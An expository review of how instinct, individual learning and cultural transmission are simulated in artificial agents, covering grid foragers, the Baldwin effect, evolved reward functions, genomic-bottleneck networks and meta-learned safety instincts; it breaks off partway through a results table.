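# Cultural learning and instinct in artificial agents: simulating human-like social learning

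## Instinct, individual learning and culture in artificial agents

People act on inborn drives, on their own experience, and on what they learn from one another. Researchers in artificial intelligence, biology and psychology have built all three into artificial agents, which are programs that observe an environment, act in it and may learn from the results. They usually do this in small simulated worlds, where they can remove one of these influences and see what changes. Biologists and psychologists use such simulations to test ideas about how culture began and what it requires. AI researchers hope that agents able to learn from one another will achieve more than agents that learn alone. If they do, it also matters whether an agent raised among others comes to share their values, since people may have to live with it.

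### A forager on a grid

Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated a very simple agent, a forager on a ten-by-ten grid with walls and four special squares worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. The forager starts near the middle and can move up, down, left or right. It loses one point for every move that earns nothing. An episode ends when the forager reaches a square that earns points or has made 40 moves. It runs through 20 episodes, keeping what it has learned from one to the next.

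The rule that hands out the points is the reward function. The rule by which the forager turns what it observes (here, the square it stands on) into a move is its policy. Reinforcement learning means adjusting the policy by trial and error so as to collect more reward. The simplest forager does this with a table. For each square s and each move a, the table holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the reward that will follow, and after every move the forager corrects one entry:

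Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new square, and "max" takes the highest entry for that square. The learning rate α sets how far each prediction error shifts the estimate, and the discount γ makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

All entries start at 1. The values used here, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, are illustrative. When the forager first reaches the 75-point square by chance, the episode ends and the entry for that last move rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × (75 − 1) = 38. In a later episode, the forager moves to the square from which it reached the reward. This move loses a point but leads to a square with an entry of 38, so the move's own entry rises to 1 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 38 − 1) = 17.1. Over repeated visits, high entries spread backwards from the reward and form a trail. The policy favours moves with high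 entries but doesn't always choose them, which leaves some room for exploration.

This forager inherits only a way of learning and a reward function. Its entries start out identical, so it has no inborn preference for any direction. It has to learn the trail alone, and solitary learning has a weakness here. Any square with a reward ends the episode, so a forager that finds the reward of 25 early may keep collecting it indefinitely. More generally, *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how such agents in small, unchanging worlds settle into repeating the same actions, generate no new data and stop learning.

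Keßler and colleagues introduced culture, the third source of behaviour, by adding a second agent to the grid, an expert with 120 episodes of practice in the same world. Some learners could observe the expert for the first ten episodes, and all of them outscored the best solitary learner while it was there. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, call the knowledge that people acquire from other people culture, and its passage from one individual to another cultural transmission. A program that takes a shorter route after watching an expert is a very limited case of cultural transmission.

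### Instincts without learning

An evolutionary algorithm can supply what the grid forager lacks at the start. The programmer creates a population of agents with randomly differing neural networks, which are simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Each agent lives for a fixed time and earns a fitness score. High scorers become parents (selection), and their offspring receive copies of their networks (inheritance). Random changes and the mixing of two parents' networks create new variation. After enough generations, agents can behave competently from their first moment, although none of them ever learned anything.

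Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026), in *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, bred foragers in this way, in a field scattered with food and poison. Food added 50 units of energy, poison removed 50, and moving and existing both used energy. The networks never changed during an agent's life. Each forager also carried a beacon that shone brighter the more energy it had, so others could in principle spot a high-energy neighbour and follow it.

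The foragers hardly ever benefited from information about their neighbours. The most successful networks received only the position of the nearest item, not whether it was food or poison. Foragers with information about their neighbours and none about food almost never reached the target score, and none did in 50 further runs of 1,000 generations each. Among the successful runs in which foragers sensed items but not neighbours, about a tenth succeeded in the first generation, before any selection, because two direct connections from the item's position to the forager's movement were enough. Charterton and colleagues conclude that their world was too simple to show whether social information helps. That seems right, because foragers that can succeed by heading for the nearest item have little to gain from sensing a neighbour's glow.

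### Four places to put an instinct

An instinct is any behaviour, bias or drive that an agent has before it learns. The instincts of Charterton's foragers are in their networks' starting weights. If such a network could also learn, it would start from the evolved weights, and experience might strengthen or erase them.

A designer can instead write the instinct into **the reward function**. *Social learning through associative processes*, a computational theory of animal learning, assumes that approaching and exploring other animals is rewarding in itself. On the grid, the forager might receive two points for any move that ends beside another forager. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward because it comes from within the agent rather than from the task. The reward doesn't specify how to get near others, so the forager has to learn that, and can learn it again if the walls move. If the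 reward were too large, the forager would stay beside its neighbour and never eat.

**A bias in attention** works earlier, on what the agent takes in. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* describes natural pedagogy, the theory that infants are innately ready to prioritise whatever comes with direct gaze or the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. Hillier, Tan and Jiang, in *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents*, mention a navigating agent whose designers gave it a similar attentional bias, towards the expert. Such a bias changes which lessons the agent is likely to pick up, but produces no useful action by itself.

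The last option is **a fixed circuit that overrides the learned policy**, as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove. A forager might step back from poison whatever its table recommends, and no amount of learning would weaken the response. One of the learners in Keßler's study comes close to this. It had a built-in rule, "take the move that brings you nearest to the expert", which the program blended with the policy the forager was learning for itself:

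policy = (1 − ω) × own policy + ω × follow the expert

With ω at 1 the rule would be a true override. Below 1, the forager's own estimates keep some influence.

These followers show a risk of relying on a fixed rule. The simplest ones did well beside the expert, but their scores collapsed when it left, falling below those of foragers that had been alone from the start. The rule had kept them on the expert's trail, so they had little experience of anywhere else. Someone who watched only the first ten episodes could easily have missed how little they had learned. A more elaborate version also kept a map of where each move leads and used it to rehearse moves between real ones. It continued to improve after the expert left and overtook the other social learners.

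### Ways of learning from others

*Social Learning in Animals* (Heyes, 1994) defines social learning as learning influenced by observing or interacting with another animal or its products. This definition covers several quite different processes.

In imitation, the learner reproduces the actions it has seen. Our forager would go up, up and left because the expert did. Psychologists usually distinguish this from emulation, in which the learner aims for the same result by any means, so our forager would head for the same square by its own route. Usage varies, and Hillier and colleagues reserve "true imitation" for learners that also model the intent behind an action. An agent doesn't need a rule for copying, since reinforcement learners readily learn to follow a better-informed agent through a maze when following brings more reward.

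Being drawn to a place where others are or have been, which biologists call local enhancement, requires even less. Heyes gives the example of rats, which are more likely to eat an unfamiliar food if other rats have left scent marks on it. The marks may only attract the rat's attention, after which it learns about the food in the ordinary way.

Local enhancement and imitation are easy to confuse. Keßler and colleagues tested a second social learner, which added a bonus to the table entry for each move it saw the expert make in a given square. They describe this as akin to local enhancement, but it looks more like imitation because the bonus goes to a particular action, whereas the follow-the-expert rule draws the forager towards a location. Foragers with the bonus matched the expert while it was present, and their performance held steady after it had gone. Heyes complains that researchers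 can rarely assign an example of social learning to one category with certainty, and she argues that most or all social learning occurs under similar conditions to ordinary learning. The simulations support her view to some extent, since every social learner used the same update rule as the solitary ones.

Hoppitt et al. (2008) list three kinds of evidence for teaching in animals: the tutor changes its behaviour when a pupil is present, the tutor is left worse off or at least gains no immediate benefit, and the pupil learns something useful. Keßler's expert does not show the first, because it walks the same way whether or not a pupil is watching.

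Finally, others can reward and punish the learner directly. A neighbour might give the forager points for leaving some food behind and take points away for grabbing it. According to *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), psychologists have often assumed that learners process such feedback in the same way as any other good or bad outcome, which on the grid would only mean a different R in the update. Alternatively, the learner could treat praise as information about how good the action was. When praise is easy to get, a learner that treats it as a reward will look for the easiest way to earn more, which a learner that treats it as information has no reason to do.

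### What would count as human-like

Many animals learn socially, so copying alone does not make an agent human-like. Four features recur in descriptions of human social learning, and a researcher can test a simulation for each.

One is faithful copying, even of useless steps. Children of three and four who are shown how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box also copy the steps that plainly do nothing. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that adults do this too and that studies have found no sign of it in other primates. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that chimpanzees copy every step when they cannot see how a box works, but tend to drop the useless ones when they can. Copying every step makes more sense for rituals, or for long recipes whose logic a beginner cannot see, than for a transparent box. The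 corresponding test for an agent is to give it a demonstration that includes a useless step and check whether it copies that step.

People also choose whom to copy. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (2026) names two such tendencies, prestige bias (learning from the successful) and conformity bias (doing what most others do). To test an agent for these biases, researchers can have it choose between demonstrators who differ in success or in number. Passing this test would by itself be weak evidence of human-like social learning, because many species copy selectively, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on social learning.

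Cumulative culture has the most exact criteria. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) set four conditions in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*: a behaviour changes, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce further improvement. Homing pigeons meet all four conditions in an experiment they cite. One bird learned a route home and then flew it with a novice. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with another novice, and continued this way for five generations. By the end, these chains flew shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs.

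If pigeons show this basic kind of accumulation, it is too low a standard for "human-like" learning. Morgan and Feldman (2024) reach the same conclusion about culture in general in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, and argue that human culture differs in being open-ended. The animal experiments that Mesoudi and Thornton review all concern a single trait improving towards a fixed optimum. The grid also has a fixed optimum, since once a forager has the shortest path to the 75 points, its descendants cannot improve on it. Human traditions branch, recombine and create new problems to solve, as the motor car did for tyre makers. A demanding test would therefore measure whether later generations of agents still find new kinds of things to do.

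The fourth feature is norms, patterns of behaviour that members of a group follow and enforce on one another. For example, turning left is a norm among foragers if they penalise neighbours who turn right and newcomers conform, but it is only a shared habit if they all turn left because the food is there. In people, the penalties may come from inborn social drives such as anger at someone who does harm, as Steven Byrnes proposes in his essay *Social drives 2*.

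### Copying behaviour and acquiring values

An agent could pass all of these tests and we still might not know its values. Values here are the things an agent pursues for their own sake, as its choices show in situations that its training did not cover.

The word "values" can be confusing here, because researchers in reinforcement learning also use it for the entries in the forager's table. When Keßler and colleagues report "value transfer" from expert to learner, they mean that the two agents' tables of expected reward come to resemble each other. The designers had given both agents the same reward function, so the agents shared a goal from the start and the experiment could not have shown a goal passing from one to the other.

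An expert and a learner with different reward functions can behave identically while the expert is present. For example, the expert might earn points for food, and the learner only for standing near the expert. Both walk to the same square every time, so an onlooker could not tell them apart. Once the expert is gone, the learner has no reason to go to that square, even though the food is still there and it has learned the way.

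A student can infer an expert's goal without adopting it. Hillier and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that derives a reward function from the expert's behaviour and then trains the student on it. The training gives the student the goal. Without it, the student only knows what the expert is trying to do, much as a card player can guess an opponent's plan and use the guess to beat him. The derived goal may also be wrong. An expert that always walks to the top corner may be seeking the food there or the corner itself.

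Children, too, can copy a model without approving of it. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied antisocial and prosocial models equally, and preferred the prosocial ones only once they knew that the task had more than one solution. That preference must come from something other than copying. An artificial agent without such a preference might adopt a cruel neighbour's habits as readily as a kind one's.

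## Evolving instincts in agents that also learn

A preference that an agent does not copy from others may be inborn. Simulated evolution can produce inborn behaviour, as it did in Charterton's foragers, but those foragers learned nothing during their lives. Most real animals do learn, and learning can help selection arrive at a good instinct or keep it from removing a bad one. Two early simulations, one of which models little more than genes and guessing, demonstrate these effects.

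### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) imagined an organism whose neural network has 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. This allows 2²⁰ (1,048,576) patterns, only one of which is useful. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection can't move a population gradually toward the useful pattern.

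Each connection has its own gene, which can be right, wrong or open. A right or wrong gene fixes the connection for life, while an open gene leaves it as a switch that the organism can set. On every trial, the organism sets all its open switches at random. If every connection is then right, it stops guessing and keeps those settings. This is a very crude form of learning, because the organism remembers nothing about failed guesses and gets no credit for near misses.

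Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, rebuilt the simulation and sets out its numbers. There are 1,000 agents. Each gene in the first generation has a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being open. An agent has up to 1,000 trials, and its fitness is

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i) / 1000

where i is the trial on which it succeeds, or 1,000 if it never does. An agent born with all 20 genes right needs no trials and scores 20. Success on trial 500 scores 10.5, and failure scores 1. Fitter agents are more likely to become parents. A child takes one parent's genes up to a randomly chosen point and the other parent's genes after it. It inherits none of the switch settings that its parents found.

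An agent with ten right genes and ten open ones has to guess the settings of ten switches. Each switch has an even chance of being set correctly, so a single trial succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. The chance of failing 1,000 times in a row is (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38%, so the agent has about a 62% chance of succeeding at some point in its life. If one of its ten right genes were wrong instead, no setting of the switches could complete the pattern, and all 1,000 trials would fail.

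Harvey's expected fitness for agents with different numbers of open genes shows how much difference learning makes:

| Genes | Chance of success per trial | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 right | no trial needed | 20.00 |
| 1 open, the rest right | 1/2 | 19.96 |
| 5 open, the rest right | 1/32 | 19.39 |
| 8 open, the rest right | 1/256 | 15.23 |
| 10 open, the rest right | 1/1,024 | 7.87 |
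| 13 open, the rest right | 1/8,192 | 2.11 |
| All 20 open | 1/1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| Any gene wrong | 0 | 1.00 |

Without learning, only the top and bottom rows would exist. Learning creates a fitness slope between them that selection can push a population up.

Fitness rises slowly at first. In a random first generation, the chance that an agent has no wrong genes is (3/4)²⁰, about 0.3%, so perhaps three of the thousand agents could succeed. These typically have about 13 open genes, which makes them only about twice as fit as the rest on average. In Harvey's runs, agents with nearly 20 times the original fitness usually appear between generations 5 and 15. Their genes then sweep through the population. The wrong versions soon disappear, while the right versions become common very quickly and then increase more slowly as the open versions decline.

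### The Baldwin effect

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning could steer evolution, and biologists now call this the Baldwin effect. At first, each generation of animals has to learn a useful behaviour. Animals with more of the right genes learn it faster and leave more offspring, so over many generations the behaviour becomes largely inborn. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning makes a partial set of the required genes useful, when without learning it would be useless.

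Agents do not inherit what their parents learned, although the process can look like the inheritance of acquired characteristics, an idea that most biologists reject. Learning only helps the parents survive to pass on the right genes they already have. Suppose that one parent has right genes in positions 1 to 10 and open genes in 11 to 20, that the other has the reverse, and that both survive to breed because they guess their ten missing settings. If the cut between their genes falls after position 10, a child can receive the ten right genes of each parent and be born with the complete pattern.

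Learning also protects a good combination of genes. Without learning, a perfect agent that mates with an ordinary one will probably have imperfect children, with no fitness advantage. Hinton and Nowlan point out that a good genotype then leaves fewer than one equally good child on average, so it dies out even if it arises many times. Learning raises that average above one.

Learning reduces the number of agents needed, but not necessarily the number of guesses. Twenty generations of 1,000 agents amount to 20,000 agents, far fewer than the million or so patterns. But each agent may make 1,000 guesses, so the population may have made up to 20 million. This is worthwhile only if a failed guess is a much smaller loss than a life. Hinton and Nowlan assume that it is, which seems reasonable for most animals, but less so for one learning which mushrooms are poisonous, because a wrong guess could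 kill it.

### Why some genes stay open

Selection doesn't replace every open gene, even though an agent born with the answer spends no time guessing. In Hinton and Nowlan's graph, about 45% of the genes are still open when the curve flattens out. Their explanation is that an agent can set a few switches correctly within a handful of trials. As the table shows, one open gene lowers an agent's score by only about 0.04 points out of 20.

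Harvey argues that open genes also persist by chance. The first highly successful agent happens to carry a mix of right and open genes. Within about ten generations, half or more of the population's genes usually descend from that one agent, so its open genes spread along with its right ones. After this, almost all agents are about equally fit, and chance differences in which ones breed can spread an open gene to the whole population. Crossing two parents cannot then bring back the right version, because no agent has it. Biologists call such random change in gene frequencies genetic drift. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one gene had become open throughout the population by generation 500.

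Harvey's runs ended with 6% to 20% of genes open, well short of 45%. He could not explain the gap but suggests, among other things, that the original graph was drawn by hand and perhaps meant only as a rough indication.

### Is the puzzle too artificial?

Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic. Most useful abilities help somewhat even when only partly developed. A forager that heads roughly towards food will eat more often than one that wanders, and selection can act on that difference without any learning. They accept that the Baldwin effect is of little interest to biologists who think most evolutionary problems already allow this kind of gradual improvement. The effect matters if many problems don't, but a simulation that assumes a single isolated fitness peak can't show how common such problems are.

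Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, go further and argue that learning is unnecessary even for the isolated peak. They calculate that in an infinite population of non-learners that reproduce without mating, the right genotype takes over almost completely in about 15 generations. A method Fontanari and Meir published in 1990 gives some 500 million generations for the same case, because it effectively reshuffles all the genes in every generation and so breaks up good combinations.

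The new figure is less damaging than it sounds because it assumes an infinite population, which contains the perfect genotype from the beginning, even if only one agent in a trillion has it. With 20 times the fitness of its rivals, that genotype needs only about ten generations to become common. The calculation therefore measures how fast a solution spreads once it exists, whereas a population of 1,000 must first wait for one to appear. The biologist John Maynard Smith estimated in 1987 that, if half the genes were right at the start, a perfect agent would appear about once in 1,000 generations, and mating would then break up its combination of genes.

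Santos and colleagues also report that finite populations that mate can reach the right settings without learning, with a probability that depends on population size and the number of genes. If so, "never solved without learning" is too strong a general claim, although it describes what Hinton and Nowlan saw. Learning seems to substitute for a larger population or more generations. However, Santos and colleagues find no clear empirical evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature and ask its supporters for plausible case histories.

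### An inborn sense of good and bad

Hinton and Nowlan's agents stop guessing when the pattern is right, which means they can recognise success. The programmers gave them this ability, but an animal has no programmer, so its ability to sense when things are going well must have evolved.

Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. Their paper omits most of the settings and all of the statistics, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation with their own settings in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. The numbers below come from the rebuilt version.

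The world is a 100-by-100 grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or health. Moving uses 0.3 units of energy, a plant restores up to 100 units, and meat from a corpse restores up to 50. A carnivore's attack takes away a tenth of full health, and so does walking into a wall. Carnivores can't see an agent that has climbed a tree, but the agent can't go anywhere until it climbs down. An agent with enough energy can reproduce, and its offspring inherit its networks with small random changes.

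Each agent has two of these networks, and both receive the same information: what lies within four squares in each direction, and the agent's own energy and health. The action network chooses a move. The evaluation network produces a single number, E, for how good the agent's present situation is. Its weights come from the agent's genes and stay fixed for life. The action network also starts with inherited weights, but learning changes them. The agent's reward for each move is the change in its own evaluation:

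r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

The agent adjusts its action network to make the same move more likely in similar situations if r is positive, and less likely if r is negative. It rehearses each lesson up to 20 times.

Suppose an agent sees a plant four squares away and takes a step towards it. The input for "plant in this direction" is 0.5 at four squares and 1 when the plant is next to the agent, so the step raises it to about 0.67. If the agent inherited a positive weight on plants in its evaluation network, E goes up and the agent learns to approach them. If it inherited a negative weight, E goes down and the agent learns equally well to keep away from its food.

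Liking plants is not quite enough either, because a plant disappears when the agent eats it and the input drops, so an agent that valued only the sight of plants would often register its meal as a loss. A positive weight on the agent's own energy level would correct this. Selection sets all such weights only through which agents live long enough to breed. The evaluation network is an evolved reward function, one of the places described earlier where an instinct can sit. Researchers have since evolved reward functions for deep neural networks as well.

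### Evolution, learning or both

Ackley and Littman compared agents that both evolved and learned with agents that did only one of these, agents with fixed random networks, and agents that moved at random. They report that evolution and learning together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo repeated the comparison with 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. Each trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

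| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random moves | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Agents that combined evolution and learning again did best, although their lead over learning alone was only about 60 steps. Learning alone also beat evolution alone, as it had in the original. Surprisingly, evolving agents that could not learn came last, behind agents that wandered at random. The gap is small, but with 4,000 trials on each side it is unlikely to be due to chance. The time limit may explain part of it, because an agent can start to learn as soon as it is born, while selection needs many generations, and 2,000 steps do not allow many.

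Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo were mainly interested in a different kind of policy, which replaced the networks with very short lists of if-then rules. Each rule applies to a degree instead of switching fully on or off. Populations with these rules survived for 1,277 steps on average with both evolution and learning, and for 1,149 with learning alone. Even with learning alone, they outlasted populations whose networks both evolved and learned. In trials this short, a suitable form of policy helped more than adding evolution to a less suitable one.

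### How faults escape selection

The most interesting results in the original come from a run in which Ackley and Littman followed one well-adapted population for millions of steps, far beyond the usual time limit. The Baldwin effect appeared there too. At first, agents had to learn to approach plants, guided by an evaluation network that favoured plants. Over many generations, this tendency became encoded in the starting weights of the action network, and newborn agents headed for food without having to learn to.

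After that, the evaluation network mattered less. In an early generation, an agent with a mutation that made this network score plants as bad would have learned to avoid food and starved. In a later generation, an agent with the same mutation approaches plants anyway, and as long as learning doesn't override this habit within its lifetime, the mutation does it very little harm. Selection against the mutation is then weak, and it can spread by drift, much as Harvey's open genes did. In this shielding effect, good inborn behaviour protects a bad inborn guide to learning, so a population may go on eating plants while inheriting a dislike of them.

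As with the expert and the learner that walked to the same square for different rewards, the agents' behaviour would not reveal the dislike until something changed. If the plants began to look different, for example, the old habit might no longer apply. The agents would then have to learn again, and their evaluation networks would train them to do the wrong thing. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the evidence comes from a single population and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's trials were too short to look for the effect.

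Learning can also shield faults in inborn behaviour from selection. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks for a pattern-recognition task and varied how much each network could learn in its lifetime. The genes improved fastest with a moderate amount of learning, and slowly with none or too much. The fitness table above suggests why. With 1,000 trials, an agent with five open genes scores almost as well as an agent with none, so selection can barely distinguish them. With only a few trials, the difference between those two would be large, but an agent with ten open genes would hardly ever succeed, so selection would have almost no fitness differences to act on in the starting population.

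### Sixty thousand agents that never learn

If learning partly makes up for a small population, a very large population might manage without it. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents on a grid of over a million squares. Each agent has its own neural network, which stays fixed for life, so all its behavior is instinctive. There is no reward or fitness score. An agent that collects enough resources can produce a copy of itself with small random changes to its network, and an agent that runs short of resources dies.

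The agents need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. The total amount of biomass never changes, and when an agent dies, its biomass stays where it died. On one map, with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents thrived in the water, but some strayed onto land, failed to find their way back and died there. Over tens of thousands of steps, most of the biomass ended up on the beach, out of reach, and the population in the sea starved.

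The populations with a built-in compass evolved a new behaviour in which agents walked inland, ate the biomass left by their dead relatives and returned to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining and count it as present once the biomass on land has fallen by at least 10% from its peak.

Some agents in an all-water world could also see the seven-by-seven block of squares around them, and they evolved to find food by sight. On a map 512 squares wide, they moved less and ate more than blind agents, and their populations averaged about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for blind agents. Both kinds of agent could also attack, which killed any agent in the nine squares in front of them and left its resources for others to eat. Sighted agents attacked 1.5% of the time and made about three kills for every four attacks. Blind agents attacked about three times as often but made roughly half as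 many kills per attack.

Bejjani and colleagues describe this as predation, although an accurate attack might also remove a competitor. When they halved the damage from each attack in a separate test, agents attacked less and populations grew, so attacking had evolved at least partly because it benefited the attacker. Other simulations have evolved altruism within groups together with hostility to outsiders, but these figures measure only how often agents killed, not which agents they killed.

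Neither sighted foraging nor accurate attack required a large population. Both appeared on a map 128 squares wide with only about 1,100 agents, and a larger map mainly made the advantage of sight more consistent from run to run. Mining depended more on map size. Agents with a compass evolved it in all four runs on each of the three largest maps, in three of four on the 128-square map, and in two of four on a map 64 squares wide, where most populations died out. Agents without a compass evolved mining on the beach in only one of 20 runs. That run was on the largest map, so a large world may have been close to a requirement for mining without a compass.

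To test whether a large world is equivalent to many small ones, Bejjani and colleagues divided the same total area and number of starting agents into 4 large worlds, 16 medium ones or 64 small ones. Mining evolved in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out. They conclude that large worlds have different dynamics, but a simpler explanation is also possible. In a large world, a single successful family can spread into areas where everyone else has died, which it cannot do if those areas are separate worlds.

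On a map 256 squares wide, populations that began with 128 agents evolved mining as often as populations that began with 8,192, because all of them soon settled at about the size the available food could support. More biomass on the same map raised the peak population from about 1,600 to about 5,400 and made mining more dependable, though it also left more on the beach to mine.

Mining is a more elaborate behaviour than setting 20 switches, yet it evolved without any learning, probably because even partial versions of it are rewarded. An agent that goes two squares inland and comes back already gains something, and one that goes three squares may gain a little more.

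## Building instincts into deep neural networks

Bejjani's agents inherited a copy of every weight in their parent's network. Animals can't inherit a brain like this, because a genome is far too small to list all the connections. Random mutation is also a slow way to improve a deep neural network, which has several layers of units and often millions of weights. Researchers have therefore looked for more efficient ways to give such networks instincts. They have generated the starting weights from a much smaller network, added a fixed network that can override the learning one, and searched for inborn rewards that lead an agent to learn useful behaviour.

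### A genome smaller than the brain

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A complete table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits, which easily fits in the worm's genome, since that can hold about 200 million. The human genome is only about ten times larger, but Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the connections of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits to list, 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold. They call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours".

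Researchers used two networks to imitate how a genome specifies a brain's wiring. A large network did the task, and a small "genome" network generated the large one's weights. In the first test, the large network had to recognise handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), 800 units in the middle and 10 outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers in all. Each unit had a label of ten binary digits. The genome network took in the labels of two units and output the strength of the connection between them, and this was repeated for every connection in the large network. In practice, the genome was a set of small networks, one for each layer. Together they had only 1,973 adjustable numbers, a compression of 322 to 1.

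The two networks train in alternation:

1. The large network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task, using 10,000 images.
2. The genome network trains to reproduce the weights that the large network has reached.
3. The genome network generates a complete set of weights. This is only an approximate copy, because the genome is too small to memorise every connection.
4. The large network starts again from this copy, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

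Each cycle discards whatever the genome could not express, so the large network has to find a solution that survives compression. In mathematical terms, the aim is to minimise

J = E₀ + γH

where E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size and then minimised the error.

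The resulting networks were competent from the start. Random guessing would score 10% on either of these tasks:

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained, uncompressed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 to 1 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 to 1 | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92 to 1 | 76% | 89% |

The genome encoded more than the overall distribution of the weights. When the experimenters shuffled the generated weights among the connections, accuracy on the digits fell to 10%, although the shuffled network learned unusually fast afterwards. The method also worked for reinforcement learning. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at a compression of about 3,500 to 1.

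Only the starting weights are inborn here, and learning can change all of them. On the photographs, the inborn skill made the networks more accurate at the start but did not make them learn faster. They improved at the same rate as networks that had started with random weights and learned to reach the same accuracy.

The head start can slow learning when the task changes. Networks that started with an instinct for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks with random weights, as if they first had to unlearn the digits. Networks that started with an instinct for classifying photographs did much better on pictures of house numbers, learning as fast as networks that had inherited the full set of photograph weights. The benefit came from the early layers, which seem to detect features common to many images. When the experimenters passed on only the last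 two layers, the networks learned more slowly than from a random start.

Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah ran. The cheetah earned reward for moving forward quickly, and ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding on its chin or back. Cheetahs with weights compressed about fivefold ran normally from the first episode. When the experimenters then increased gravity by half, the compressed cheetahs did badly at first but recovered within several hundred episodes. Uncompressed ones took much longer because their solutions no longer worked. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that a small genome discourages solutions that exploit quirks of one environment. This conclusion is plausible, but the main comparison used four training runs, and a fivefold compression is mild compared with the others.

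The experiments show that a compact genome can hold an instinct, but not that natural selection would find such a genome. Both networks learned by gradient descent, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. The large network's learning also changed the genome, so this was inheritance of acquired characteristics, which did not occur in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

Other researchers have tried different codes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome gives each connection a range of likely strengths instead of one fixed value. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) discusses a method closer to biology, in which evolution sets only the probability that one type of cell connects to another. These probabilities were enough to produce some inborn control of movement. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through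 a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to reservoirs, networks whose units feed signals back to one another.

### A fixed network that can overrule learning

An instinct in the starting weights can't protect an agent for long if learning can erase it. Rats avoid a compound in the urine of carnivores without having to learn to, and it would be dangerous for them to unlearn this by experiment. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, therefore put the instinct in a network of its own, which stays fixed throughout the agent's life. A separate policy network learns. Their outputs combine as follows:

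action = s × policy's action + (1 − s) × instinct's action

This resembles the formula that blended a forager's own policy with a rule for following the expert, except that the instinct network sets a new value of s at every step. It can keep s near 1 in open space, leaving the policy almost unchanged, and lower s towards 0 near a hazard to override the policy.

The agent moves around a flat area with four hazardous zones and must reach one of four goals. It starts in the centre, knows its own position and senses the hazards with eight range-finders, but cannot see the goal. It learns where the goal is only from its reward. The reward at each step is the negative of the agent's distance from the goal, with a further penalty of 10 if the step is inside a hazard. A trip lasts at most 20 steps.

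Training has two loops. The outer loop is an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 480 agents. An agent's genes hold the starting weights of its policy, all the weights of its instinct and its learning rate. In the inner loop, each agent practises for 2,000 steps with one of the four goals, adding random variation to its moves, and then updates its policy. It then makes a final trip without the variation. The policy returns to its inherited weights before each new goal. An agent's fitness is the reward for the final trip minus the penalties from practice, summed over the four goals. The best tenth of the population become parents of the next generation.

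Hazards during practice reduce an agent's fitness, so evolution favours agents that are safe while they learn as well as afterwards. Agents don't pass on what they learn to their offspring, so this approach is closer to Hinton and Nowlan's simulation than the genomic bottleneck is.

In the final test, agents practised for about 4,000 steps before a single update. Grbic and Risi compared the complete agent with four others:

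| Agent | Score for approaching the goal | Hazard violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and evolved instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| The same agent with its instinct removed | −8.2 | 8.6 |
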